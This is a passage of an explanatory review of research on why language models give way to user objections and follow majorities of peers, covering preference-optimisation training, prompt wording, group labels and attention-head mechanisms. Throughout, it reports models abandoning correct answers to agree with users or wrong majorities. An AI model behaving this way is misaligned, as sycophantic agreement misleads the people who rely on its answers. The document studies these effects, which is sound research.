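Preference optimisation can increase agreement even when the preferred responses are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. The evidence comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, August 2026), which followed OLMo 3 7B, a model with public training data and checkpoints, through SFT, DPO and RLVR.

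Blank and colleagues used 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and they counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. They also tried six objections that named a particular wrong option. The table gives the results for OLMo 3 and for Tülu 3, another open model.

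| Checkpoint | Gave way when the user named no alternative | Gave way when the user named a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B after RLVR | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B after RLVR | 5.3% | 65.7% |

DPO more than doubled OLMo 3's rate on the plain objections. Its DPO data had two main parts of 125,000 pairs each. In one, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. In the other, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from the outputs of 23 models. When Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT checkpoint on each part separately, the rate was 38.1% with the Qwen pairs and 21.1% with the pairs GPT-4.1 picked.

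They then trained 15 more models, changing only which teachers wrote the chosen and rejected responses. The student's rate rose with the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates, which accounted for about three quarters of the variation (R² = 0.76). Swapping the original teachers, so that the small model wrote the chosen responses, cut the student's rate to 0.6%.

Only 4% of the preference pairs had more than one turn, and just 11 of the roughly 260,000 involved a user correcting a fact. An AI judge scored how strongly each response endorsed the user's position, and the scores for chosen and rejected responses were almost equal. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. The first step of the usual argument, that preference data favors sycophantic responses, therefore fails for this data, yet the model still became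 more sycophantic.

DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting point. If teacher C writes every chosen response and teacher R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is ln[p_C(y)/p_R(y)], where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the teachers' probabilities of writing response y. The student therefore learns to be more like C and less like R. This can include how C handles objections, even if no training pair contains an objection.

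The student can also give way more often than the model whose responses it was trained on. Qwen3 32B gave way 13.6% of the time, while the student trained on its responses did so 38.1% of the time. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate only to 21.3%, while six other contrastive methods raised it at least as much as DPO did. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not lower the rate, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly across the data.

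The teachers' sycophancy may not be the whole cause, because larger teachers also differ in many other ways. Qwen3 14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, yet choosing its responses over the smaller model's raised the student's sycophancy rate to 24.5%, while choosing the smaller model's lowered it to 6.6%. Size doesn't explain everything either, because with two OLMo 2 teachers, the student became more sycophantic when the chosen responses came from the smaller but more sycophantic one.

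Majority-following might spread in the same way. The more capable models in the consensus experiments had steeper curves, so a student trained to resemble a large model rather than a small one might acquire a higher β without training on lists of opinions. Blank and colleagues did not test this. DPO lowered sycophancy in Tülu 3, whose original preference pairs came from a varied pool of models, so any such effect would depend on the training recipe.

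### Material to act on

The right-hand column of the table may be more relevant to majority-following, because a list of friends' opinions also names the options. In that column, OLMo 3 gave way almost every time after SFT alone, so preference optimisation (DPO) could barely increase the rate.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could teach a model to follow a majority without rewarding agreement. Its example prompts contain documents to summarise, facts to use and constraints to meet, and the example responses generally use them. A model trained on enough of these examples may learn to use whatever is in the prompt. It would then use a list of opinions when asked to choose. If this is right, the model should also use a list that has nothing to do with people, and stop when told that the list is irrelevant.

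Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an option makes base models more likely to choose it. Some of the effect therefore exists before SFT, so the 97.5% figure doesn't prove that SFT is responsible.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, suggest that instruction tuning and preference optimisation both reward deference to the prompt's contents, and that this deference may extend to groups. They told four post-trained models that up to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same yes-or-no answer, which they chose at random so that it was right half the time. They did not compare training stages.

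Friends influenced the models about as much as other language models did. If the models had learned to please people, we would expect them to defer more to friends than to machines, so this result fits the SFT account better. The influence was small when the models knew the answer. On reading questions, they followed nine wrong language models 16% of the time, compared with an error rate of 10–12% on their own. They followed nine wrong experts 37% of the time, so they did not treat everything in the prompt alike.

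### Rewards without a rater

In RLVR, a program checks the answer, so there is no rater to please. Shapira and colleagues note that such a reward favours agreement over correctness only if it is badly specified. Consistent with this, the table shows that RLVR changed how often each model gave way to plain objections by less than two percentage points. An ordinary maths or coding problem also doesn't list other people's answers, so there is no majority to follow. RLVR could still teach majority-following if the prompts included other agents' answers and those answers were usually right. If they were often wrong, it should teach the model to check them.

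Reinforcement learning in which several agents train together could reward agreement with peers directly. If 51 agents each earn a point for ending up with the most popular letter, an agent that sees 30 others on A and 20 on B does best to choose A every time, so training would push β up without limit. A reward for the team's correct answer would instead favour following the majority only when it was likely to be right, and an agent that caught a shared mistake would earn more by dissenting.

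This kind of training is unlikely to explain why the OpenAI models in the consensus experiments followed the majority, if OpenAI trained them as it described in 2025. It said that a single model writes responses to a prompt and receives a rating for them. This kind of training is a more plausible cause in newer models that developers train to work in teams.

### From the user to strangers

The main objection to the post-training explanation is that rewarding a model for pleasing the user does not necessarily make it defer to strangers in a list, especially when the user has stated no view, as in the consensus experiments.

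Several findings support the objection. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models give in much more to a wrong claim introduced by "I believe" than to one introduced by "They believe". In Blank and colleagues' tests, all nine of the released models they used as teachers gave way at least 97% of the time when a user insisted on a particular wrong option and told the model to acknowledge its mistake. When the user said only that "someone" thought it might be that option, six of the nine gave way less than 20% of the time. The second wording is also more tentative, which could account for some of the difference.

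A further difficulty is that GPT-3.5 Turbo barely followed majorities in the consensus experiments, although it was one of five assistants that Sharma and colleagues found to be consistently sycophantic towards users. The tasks were different, and the model versions may have been too, but sycophancy towards a user evidently doesn't guarantee a high β.

Defenders can reply that in most preference data, the user is the only person with an opinion, so "agree with the user" and "agree with the opinions in the prompt" earn the same reward, and the model could learn either rule. Yao and colleagues offer some evidence that models learn the broader one. In three of the four base model families they studied, post-training increased the influence of both the user and a professor quoted in the prompt. In the fourth, it left both roughly unchanged.

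*Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) calls conformity to a group "scaled sycophancy". Across 15 models, those that gave in more often to one authoritative user also gave in more often to three agreeing agents. In three open models, the two kinds of pressure shifted the internal activations in similar directions. But a model whose answers are easy to change would give in to both kinds of pressure, whatever the cause, so the correlation does not show that post-training created either tendency.

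In the formula for P(m), the log-odds of choosing the first option are 2βm. Suppose the broader rule is correct and the learned reward for choosing the first option over the second is g·m, so that siding with a larger majority brings more reward. Optimisation of strength s then adds s·g·m to the log-odds, which raises β by s·g/2 without changing the curve's functional form. Post-training could therefore steepen a curve that pretraining had already produced, or create one where β had been zero, and the finished model's curve would look the same either way.

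## The case for the prompt

With the same weights, a model can flatter, disagree or count letters, depending on the prompt. According to the prompt explanation, training leaves a model able to use a list of opinions in many ways, and the experimenter's wording determines which one it uses. The consensus prompt contains little besides the list, and a cooperative reader would assume that the list was included for a reason.

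If this is right, β depends on both the model and the prompt, and it should change a lot when the wording changes. Researchers can separately vary the system prompt, the question, the labels on the other agents, the names of the options and the format of the answer.

### Five ways of asking

In the 2025 version of the consensus study, De Marzo and colleagues measured P(m) under five prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, with 50 agents. One was the standard prompt about friends and their opinions, and two replaced the friends with "people". The other two first told the model that it had recently joined a social network. One of these listed the groups its friends had joined and asked which it wanted to join.

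GPT-4 Turbo's curve hardly changed across the five prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet departed somewhat from the tanh curve under one prompt, and Llama 3 70B produced very different curves under two. The estimate that Llama groups stop reaching consensus at around 30 agents comes from one prompt, so it may not hold for others.

The word "friends" can't be what matters, at least for GPT-4 Turbo. But the five prompts are too alike to test the broader explanation. They all list people with their choices and ask the model for its own. None of them leaves out the people, calls the list irrelevant or asks for an independent choice.

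De Marzo and colleagues made a bigger change to the question by showing models a sequence of k's and z's with the instruction "Reply with the most frequent letter appearing in the following sequence". In the harder version, k made up between 40% and 60% of the letters. With 51 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly 84% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 73.5%. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo barely follows a majority of friends, while GPT-4 Turbo follows one closely. Accuracy also didn't fall rapidly as sequences got longer, whereas β fell in larger groups.

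GPT-3.5 Turbo can find the majority but makes little use of it when asked which opinion to support. De Marzo and colleagues take this as a strong indication that the social nature of the prompt matters. But they removed the people from the prompt and also asked for a count instead of a choice, and either change could explain the difference.

### Names for the options

With "yes" and "no" as the options, the models leaned so far towards "yes" that swapping the names at random between turns did not correct the measurement. The formula with a bias term shows why. If everyone on the list holds "yes", a model with β = 3 and a bias of h = 1 towards "yes" answers "yes" almost every time. If everyone holds "no", β(m + h) = 3(−1 + 1) = 0, so the model answers "no" only half the time. Swapping the names averages these two cases, so the model appears to follow a unanimous list 75% of the time, when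 without the bias it would do so 99.8% of the time. With a bias of only 0.1, the average is 99.7%, so swapping works well for options with little bias, such as the letters k and z.

The averaged curve for "yes" and "no" didn't reach 0% or 100% at its ends. It also fell in places where it should have risen. A constant bias can't explain that, because the average of two rising curves also rises. Unless the drops were noise, a larger majority sometimes made the models less likely to join it.

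Using other names made much less difference. De Marzo and colleagues tried four pairs of names on three models, and only the Llama model responded differently, for one pair. So majority-following isn't specific to the letters k and z.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to use meaningful words while measuring the model's bias toward them. The model first fills in a blank in a sentence many times on its own, and its most frequent word serves as the equivalent of Asch's matching line. The researchers then set this word against words the model chose less often, so they know in advance how strong a preference the other participants' answers have to overcome.

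The consensus prompt also requires the model to answer with only an opinion in square brackets, so the model can't reason in writing before it chooses or say that it has no preference.

### Experts, friends and other models

Changing only the labels on a list of answers can change a model's own answer. Bajaj and Tiganj tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. On every task they tried, answers labelled as coming from experts had much more influence than those labelled as coming from friends or other language models. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, the models followed nine wrong experts 39% of the time and nine wrong language models 15.5% of the time. On moral judgements, the figures were 64% and 39%.

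For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj could also read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly. On the reading questions, nine friends who gave the wrong answer raised that answer's log-odds by 2.31 on average, nine language models by 3.70 and nine experts by 7.97, which multiplies the odds by about 10, 40 and 2,900. The four models together still resisted nine wrong experts on most reading questions, presumably because they started out very sure of the right answer. Counting changed answers can therefore miss a large shift in the probabilities.

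In another experiment, one human and one language model disagreed, so there was no majority to follow. The models changed the answer they had given alone only 4–13% of the time, depending on the task and the label. When they did, they moved towards a human expert in 81–95% of cases, but towards a human friend in only 28–40%.

Each label seems to give a vote a different weight, much as "scientists" and "judges" did in the visual tasks of Bellina and colleagues. If so, a model might side with 20 experts against 30 friends, and a β based only on the number of people would not explain why. These experiments also mix the group's influence with the user's. The user reports the opinions in a sentence such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question", and a model might defer partly because the user bothered to ask them.

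### Blue and green

An expert is more likely to be right than a friend, so a model has some reason to treat them differently. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested labels that give no such reason. They used 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks were a text version of Asch's line test, four sets of science and mathematics questions, and four sets of multi-step deduction problems.

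Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. They then showed it the same question with seven replies from "previous participants", who all gave the same wrong letter, and allowed it to reply only with a letter. The models switched to the participants' answer 13.3% of the time.

Next, the researchers added a one-sentence group assignment to the system prompt and a group label beside each reply. The groups were AI assistants and humans in one version, the model's own family and GPT models in another, and Group Blue and Group Green, with no explanation of the colours, in the third. Averaged over the three versions, conformity rose to 16.7% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group (the in-group) and fell to 7.6% when it came from the other group (the out-group).

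The meaningless colours produced the widest gap. Models followed a wrong majority from their own colour 16.4% of the time and one from the other colour 4.2% of the time, and swapping the colours changed these rates by less than a percentage point. When the groups were model families, the rates were 16.4% and 6.9%. When they were AI assistants and humans, the rates were 17.4% and 11.8%, and the rate for human majorities was not reliably different from the 13.3% baseline. Soffer and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught models to take people seriously, or that models were already treating unlabelled participants as human.

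In the 1990 human experiment on which the study was based, conformity was 32% without groups, 58% with an in-group majority and 8% with an out-group majority. The models' conformity changed in the same directions, but their in-group effect was much smaller and less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 6.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 to 9.1 for the out-group drop.

This is better evidence for the prompt explanation than the five paraphrases are. A sentence irrelevant to the question, along with matching labels, changed the influence of the same seven replies by a factor of almost four.

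### Allies and written reasoning

In Asch's 1951 results, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues tested this on 12 language models by having one of the seven participants answer correctly. Without group labels, the ally made no difference on average (conformity was 13.3% with no ally and 14.1% with one). Five of the models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, conformed more with an ally. The four largest conformed slightly less, and their conformity fell almost to zero as the number of allies rose to five.

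With group labels, the effect depended on which group the ally came from. The table also shows the results with chain of thought, where the researchers asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering.

| Group of the wrong majority | Reply | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Letter only | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other | Letter only | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
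| Model's own | Reasoning first | 8.1% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| Other | Reasoning first | 5.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

When the models replied with only a letter, a correct answer from an ally in the majority's group had little effect on conformity. But a correct answer from the other group raised the models' conformity to their own group's mistake from 16.7% to 21.4%. Soffer and colleagues call this non-rational, since a correct answer ought to help no matter who gives it.

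A simple rule would produce all four of these results without any loyalty to a group. The model learns from the list which answer goes with which label, then gives the answer that goes with its own label. If six Blues say C and one Green says B, the colours predict the answers perfectly, so a Blue model should say C. It should say B if the colours are swapped. An ally from the majority's own group weakens the pattern only slightly. Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that a label may work through a shallow association like this.

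Their results for safety credentials show that the meaning of the labels also matters, not just whether they match. The labels described participants as, for example, "safety-audited" or "unaudited". When the researchers assigned the model to the group without the credential, it followed a wrong majority with the credential more often (18.9%) than one from its own group (11.8%). If only matching mattered, it would have followed its own group more often.

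Having models reason before answering halved their conformity to an unlabelled majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Soffer and colleagues conclude that it also suppresses most of the group effects, because neither the in-group rate (8.1%) nor the out-group rate (5.6%) differs reliably from 6.7%. But in their direct comparison of the two groups, the gap of about 2.4 points is statistically clear (p = 0.001), and the in-group rate is almost one and a half times the out-group rate. The answer format therefore has a large effect on how often models conform, but their conformity still depends on who is in the majority.

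### System prompts, visible and hidden

A system prompt that asked for cooperation could explain the results of the consensus experiments. De Marzo and colleagues show no system prompt in the prompt they published and mention none in their description of the method, although they don't state outright that they left it empty. If they did, the prompt explanation has to rest on the list and the question. Even then, the model's behaviour would partly reflect post-training, which gives it a default way of behaving when nobody has assigned it a role.

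Other experiments mention the majority in the system prompt. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had models choose between "apple" and "banana" in a meeting of 20 participants. As with k and z, there was no right answer, but the system prompt included the rule that the group would decide by majority vote, and the user prompt gave the model an initial preference. This is a good way to study how social context affects a vote, but it provides less evidence about why models follow a majority when the prompt attaches no importance to one.

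BenchForm, an earlier benchmark, shows how far a system prompt can work in the other direction. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice questions. Six other agents answered before the model did. In some tests the other agents simply gave wrong answers. In the "trust" test they answered several earlier questions correctly before giving a wrong answer, and in the "doubt" test they were wrong at first and then right.

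Weng and colleagues report that larger majorities produce more conformity. When they cut the majority from six agents to three in the doubt test, Llama 3 70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6%. But the final majority in that test is right, and the rate counts the questions on which the model abandons a correct answer that the others share. It therefore measures distrust of a group with a bad record, which is almost the opposite of following a majority. In the trust test, which is closer to the subject here, Qwen2 72B went against the general trend. Its conformity rose from about 30% to 39.9% when one of the six agents broke away. Allies were similarly unhelpful in the group-identity study.

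As a remedy, they replaced the usual system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", with three personas meant to encourage independent thinking. They measured independence as the share of the questions a model got right alone that it also got right in both the trust and doubt tests. The personas raised this share from 28.6% to 40.0% for Llama 3 70B and from 57.6% to 68.6% for Qwen2 72B.

Asking the models to double-check their answers had less consistent effects. Independence in Llama 3 70B rose to 68.5%, and its conformity in the trust test fell from 44.4% to 22.8%. In Qwen2 72B, conformity in that test rose from 30.5% to 45.0%, because on reflection the model tended to drop its own answer and side with the majority. Only a difference between the models can explain why the same request had opposite effects.

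Commercial products make such comparisons harder. A chat app usually places the company's own instructions before the conversation, and the company may keep them private or change them without notice. Someone who pastes the consensus prompt into an app therefore tests the model and these instructions together. An instruction to be agreeable could make β steep, and a warning against flattery could make it shallow. Varying the majority within one app is still a fair test as long as the instructions stay the same, but it measures the β of the product and can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the instructions. A difference between two companies' apps may have nothing to do with their models.

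Researchers can avoid most of this by using dated model versions through a programming interface, as De Marzo and colleagues did, though they must trust that the provider adds no text of its own. With open-weight models, they can control the whole prompt. Even then, they may not know what the training rewarded. Soffer and colleagues point out that developers publish much about how models should treat users, but little about how much weight models should give another agent's answer when they disagree with it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether models favour AI peers because of their training or in spite of it.

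### Triggers and origins

A prompt can double or halve a language model's conformity without being the origin of its tendency to follow a majority. Similarly, the question "What is 7 + 5?" triggers addition, but it isn't how the model learned to add. A network with random weights would not follow the majority, however suggestively the prompt was worded, so training must supply something for the prompt to act on.

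The prompt also can't explain the differences between models in the consensus experiments. All ten models received the same standard prompt, yet β was below 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and above 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A change in the prompt can explain why the same model behaves differently, as when the same 12 models gave way to Blues and resisted Greens. Even then, the prompt did not include any statement that a Blue should discount what Greens say. Soffer and colleagues think the models most likely learned this from training text, which has many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders.

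Defenders of the prompt explanation can reply that training supplied something much more general than majority-following, such as a habit of using whatever the prompt provides. The majority would then matter only because the experimenters provided a list and little else. This position is reasonable, and it fits the account in which supervised fine-tuning teaches models to use the material in the prompt. It also implies that a model with a steep β should ignore the list once the prompt gives it something else to use, even if the list is still there.

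The out-group results come closest to showing this, since models almost ignored a wrong majority of the other colour. But those questions had right answers, which the models had already found on their own. The choice between k and z has no right answer for a model to fall back on. A Blue model facing a list of Greens might follow them anyway, choose at random, or side with the minority, which would make β negative.

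## The case for emergent computation

A model may follow the majority because it is good at using its prompt. According to the emergent-computation explanation, training built general procedures for copying tokens, counting them and inferring a rule from examples, and a list of opinions activates these procedures. They could have developed from training on tables, recipes and computer code alone, without rewards for agreement or text about people who conform.

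Emergent computation describes how a model gets from a list to a letter, but not where the procedures it uses came from. They must have come from training, mostly pretraining, because copying makes the next token easier to predict. Emergent computation is therefore a rival to imitation of human conformity and to rewarded agreement, but it fits well with list continuation because it describes the procedures that would carry it out. It also has to explain why a model would use a copying procedure when the prompt asks for its opinion. The word "emergent" here doesn't imply that the behaviour appears suddenly in models above a certain size, as it often does in AI research.

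### Copying from a list

Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described a type called the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. A prompt might list three agents and break off at a fourth: "X7v: k, keY: z, 91c: k, gew:".

1. In an early layer, another head marks each token with the token before it, so both k's and the z now carry the mark of a colon.
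2. At the last colon, the induction head attends to the tokens with that mark, which are the three letters.
3. It copies what it attends to by raising those letters' scores. If it divides its attention evenly, k gets twice as large a boost as z.

Nothing in this procedure refers to a majority. The model leans towards k because there are more k's to copy.

However, an induction head that needs an exact match would find nothing to copy in the consensus prompt. The list has no colons, the random names never repeat, and the reply starts with a square bracket, which never comes before a letter in the list. The explanation therefore only works if some heads match more loosely, by role or meaning.

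Researchers have found such heads by studying few-shot prompts, which give a model several worked examples and then a new case. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared 12 models and found that few-shot learning depends mainly on heads that carry a compact encoding of the task. Many of these were induction heads earlier in training. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the heads which attend to the examples' labels are often the same across seven datasets, as one would expect of a general-purpose procedure.

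*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most complete account of how such heads work together. Gao and Gao showed three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters up to 12 sentences, each labelled with an invented word such as "foo" or "bar" according to its sentiment or topic. At each label, about 20 heads in the middle layers record what kind of sentence came before it. When the model reaches a new sentence, about 90 "reader" heads find the records that match it and copy the corresponding labels. Switching off 20 readers in Qwen3 4B roughly halved the odds of the right label, while switching off 20 random heads made almost no difference.

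A circuit like this could make a model give the answer that goes with its own label. That simple rule would explain most of the results with Blue and Green participants, but Gao and Gao did not test groups.

### A bias towards the frequent label

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao and colleagues described a bias in few-shot prompts that looks much like majority-following: a model tends to choose the label that most of the examples carry. *BiasICL* (2025) reports the same bias in models that read medical images. When the number of examples stayed the same but more of them showed malignant skin lesions, the models called more new lesions malignant. The increase was mostly close to linear, which looks more like frequency matching than amplification. But the models could also use evidence from the new image itself, not only the examples.

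Copying heads could produce both this bias and the consensus curve. Only the random names distinguish the entries in a list of friends, so suppose the heads attend to all entries equally. The share of attention on A minus the share on B is then m. If a list unanimous for A would raise the log-odds of A by G, the actual list raises them by G·m. The log-odds in the formula for P(m) are 2βm, so β = G/2. A β of 3 would require the heads to make A about 400 times as likely as B when everyone holds A.

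This predicts that β won't depend on group size, because only the shares matter. A measurement by Gao and Gao is consistent with this. One strong reader put 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine. The prediction roughly fits the May 2026 study but not the *Science Advances* study, where something else must have weakened β in larger groups.

Perfectly even attention would also make β fall as the sampling temperature rose, but β did not fall. Neither uneven attention nor the last-five rule predicts such a fall. If the heads in effect weigh n entries from a long list and the model picks the letter with the most weight, β is about 0.8√n, so a β of 3.5 would require about 20 entries. On this account, some models have a steeper curve than others because they weigh more entries.

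### Agents naming an object

Amplification also appeared in an experiment with less social framing than the consensus prompt. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents chose among meaningless five-letter labels, such as "fmhja", for an unnamed object. At each step, one agent chose a label and another added it to a memory of the last 20 labels it had heard. The prompt included this memory and a statement that both players were repeatedly choosing a label for the same object. It mentioned no reward or goal of agreement, although "the same object" could hint that the labels ought to match.

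The groups nearly always agreed on one label anyway. In the main experiment, the 24 agents ran in equal numbers on a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, and each model's agents started with memories full of their own label. In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often. When three models of similar size from different families played together, none had a clear advantage.

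The models that follow their context most closely lead the group because, at the start, an agent's memory contains only its own model's label. An agent that strongly amplifies the majority in its memory keeps repeating that label even after it has heard several others, while an agent that follows its memory loosely soon starts to repeat what it hears.

Minegishi and colleagues measured this amplification with an "assertion strength" w, which is zero for an agent that matches frequencies. With two labels and a nearly even split, their formula is equivalent to a majority force of β = 1 + w/2. Converting their estimates gives:

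| Family | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

All nine models amplify the majority, though the smallest Qwen 3.5 model barely does. The estimates come from the same runs they are meant to explain, so they show that the account is consistent but not that it can predict the winner.

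Longer memories slowed agreement and generally made the larger model's label more likely to win. In groups of 24 agents running on Gemma 4, the largest model's label won 42% of the time when agents remembered six labels, 83% when they remembered 20 and 78% when they remembered 40. This makes sense if larger models are better at using a long list of labels.

The order of the labels in memory also affected the agents' choices. Besides following the majority, the agents behaved as if they repeated the latest label 11–31% of the time, depending on the model. The prompt always showed the latest label first, so the effect could come from its recency or its position at the top. Either way, the entries do not count equally, which must be true for the copying account to explain why temperature made so little difference.

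Minegishi and colleagues suggest that induction heads and similar copying circuits cause the amplification, but they did not look inside the models. The open-weight models they used had also been post-trained, which could have caused the amplification.

### The heads that carry a user's opinion

To find out why models agree with users, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used activation patching, which tests which parts of a model cause it to change its answer. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves its activations, and then runs it on a second prompt that differs in one respect. During the second run, the researcher replaces one activation with the corresponding one saved from the first run. If the model goes back to its first answer, the difference in that activation caused the change in answer.

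Researchers used science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user added something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They patched activations at the last token of the prompt from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. The right answer began to return at about layer 12 of 32. As a control, they swapped the letters attached to two answers, which changes the correct letter without adding an opinion. Patching had no effect on these prompts until layer 17. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model settles on an answer.

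Patching individual heads revealed "opinion heads" in the earlier layers, which carry what the user said, and "answer retrieval heads" in the later layers, which fetch the answer whether or not anyone has given an opinion. On questions selected because the model gave way, replacing the output of four opinion heads cut the rate at which it adopted the user's mistake from 100% to 13.5%. Turning off one head raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the plain questions by no more than 6. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

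The opinion heads are not induction heads. Chen and colleagues fed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and looked for heads that found and copied the right continuation. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads did this, none of them among the ten strongest opinion heads. Eight of those ten opinion heads also stayed in the top ten when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

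The simplest version of emergent computation therefore fails to explain the effect of a user's opinion, because the model does more than copy a token. A broader version fits better, since the opinion heads seem to pass on a pointer to the answer the user prefers, and general-purpose heads then retrieve that answer. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were already among the ten strongest in the base model, and instruction tuning more than doubled their average effect while leaving retrieval almost unchanged. This suggests that post-training strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had built.

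The name "opinion head" may still overstate what these heads do. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested heads that mattered for simple calculations and whose activations revealed which calculation the prompt asked for. Moving one head's activation from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them made the addition answer more likely, but so did a control activation that should not have had this effect. The patch had moved general context from the prompt rather than the instruction to add. Chen and colleagues likewise found that opinion heads had little effect when moved to an unrelated question. They take this as a sign that the heads hold a pointer, which means nothing outside its own prompt, but more diffuse context could also fail to transfer.

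### From one user to several peers

All of this concerns one user who states one opinion. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, used activation patching to study pressure from a group. They showed the same Llama model arguments for a wrong answer from three other models, then asked it 400 humanities questions it could answer correctly alone. It switched to the wrong answer on 76% of them. Patching restored almost none of its confidence in the right answer at layers up to 12, but nearly all of it from layer 18 on. The effect came from the attention heads, and the layers' other main components, the MLPs, contributed almost nothing.

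These layers overlap with those where a user's opinion enters and the model retrieves its answer, so the two kinds of pressure may act through a similar pathway. Neither study tested whether the same attention heads handle both.

Much of the group's influence came from a sentence stating that all three members agreed. When the prompt gave the three arguments without names, the model switched to their answer 36% of the time. Adding the sentence raised this to 81%. That sentence would not affect a procedure that only tallies answers, so the model must also respond to the statement of consensus.

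Kumarappan and Mujoo also varied how many of four other models were wrong. When those models' arguments appeared in the user's message, the model gave way 13% of the time with three wrong and 80% with all four wrong. When the same arguments appeared as the model's own earlier replies, it gave way 60% and 97.5% of the time. The researchers describe the model as a unanimity detector in the first case and a majority detector in the second.

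The formula with a bias term suggests a simpler reading. Both jumps correspond to a β of about 3.3, and only the bias towards the right answer differs (h is about 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second). The model may weigh votes the same way in both cases but start with a firmer belief in its own answer when the arguments come from the user. The fit is rough because the questions had four options and the formula allows for two.

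Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure mostly suppresses the model's features behind the correct answer, because restoring those features made the wrong answer less likely. This explanation is harder to apply to k and z, because there is no correct answer to suppress, so something must actively favour the popular letter.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) offers more evidence that models take more from their peers than the letter of an answer. It examined questions that require an intermediate step, or "bridge", to reach the answer. Agents that gave in to a wrong majority also represented the bridge to the majority's answer, even though no peer had stated it. For Qwen3.5 4B, the readout score for these agents was 0.40 above a control, compared with 0.02 for agents that had seen only one peer name the wrong answer and had kept their own. The study does not conclude that the agents worked out their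 peers' reasoning.

### Counting and capability

If majority-following is a by-product of skill with the prompt, more capable models should do it more. De Marzo and colleagues found this in the ten models they tested. The largest group that could reach consensus grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and five other benchmarks gave similar results. The amount of text a model could take in predicted its β less well, with a correlation of 0.49 that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

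The ability to count cannot explain the pattern. In the researchers' letter-counting test, all ten models were right 94–99% of the time on the easier sequences and 71.5–95% of the time on the nearly balanced ones. If their mistakes follow the tanh curve, even the lowest of these scores corresponds to a β of about 5, more than a thousand agents need for consensus. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the shorter balanced lists corresponds to about 10, far above its β with the list of friends. (The counting test used a slightly later version of the model.)

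Since weaker models can find the majority, a defender of emergent computation must argue that they fail to follow it when the prompt doesn't trigger the procedure. An explicit request to count triggers it in every model, while a list of friends does so reliably only in the more capable ones. Those models may be better at noticing a pattern that nobody has pointed out, or their developers may have trained them differently.

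In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) found almost no rank correlation (0.07) between capability and conformity across eight models. GPT-4o mini, the weakest, conformed least (64%), but DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest, conformed less (79%) than Llama 3.3 70B (92%). With only eight models, a correlation had to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one.

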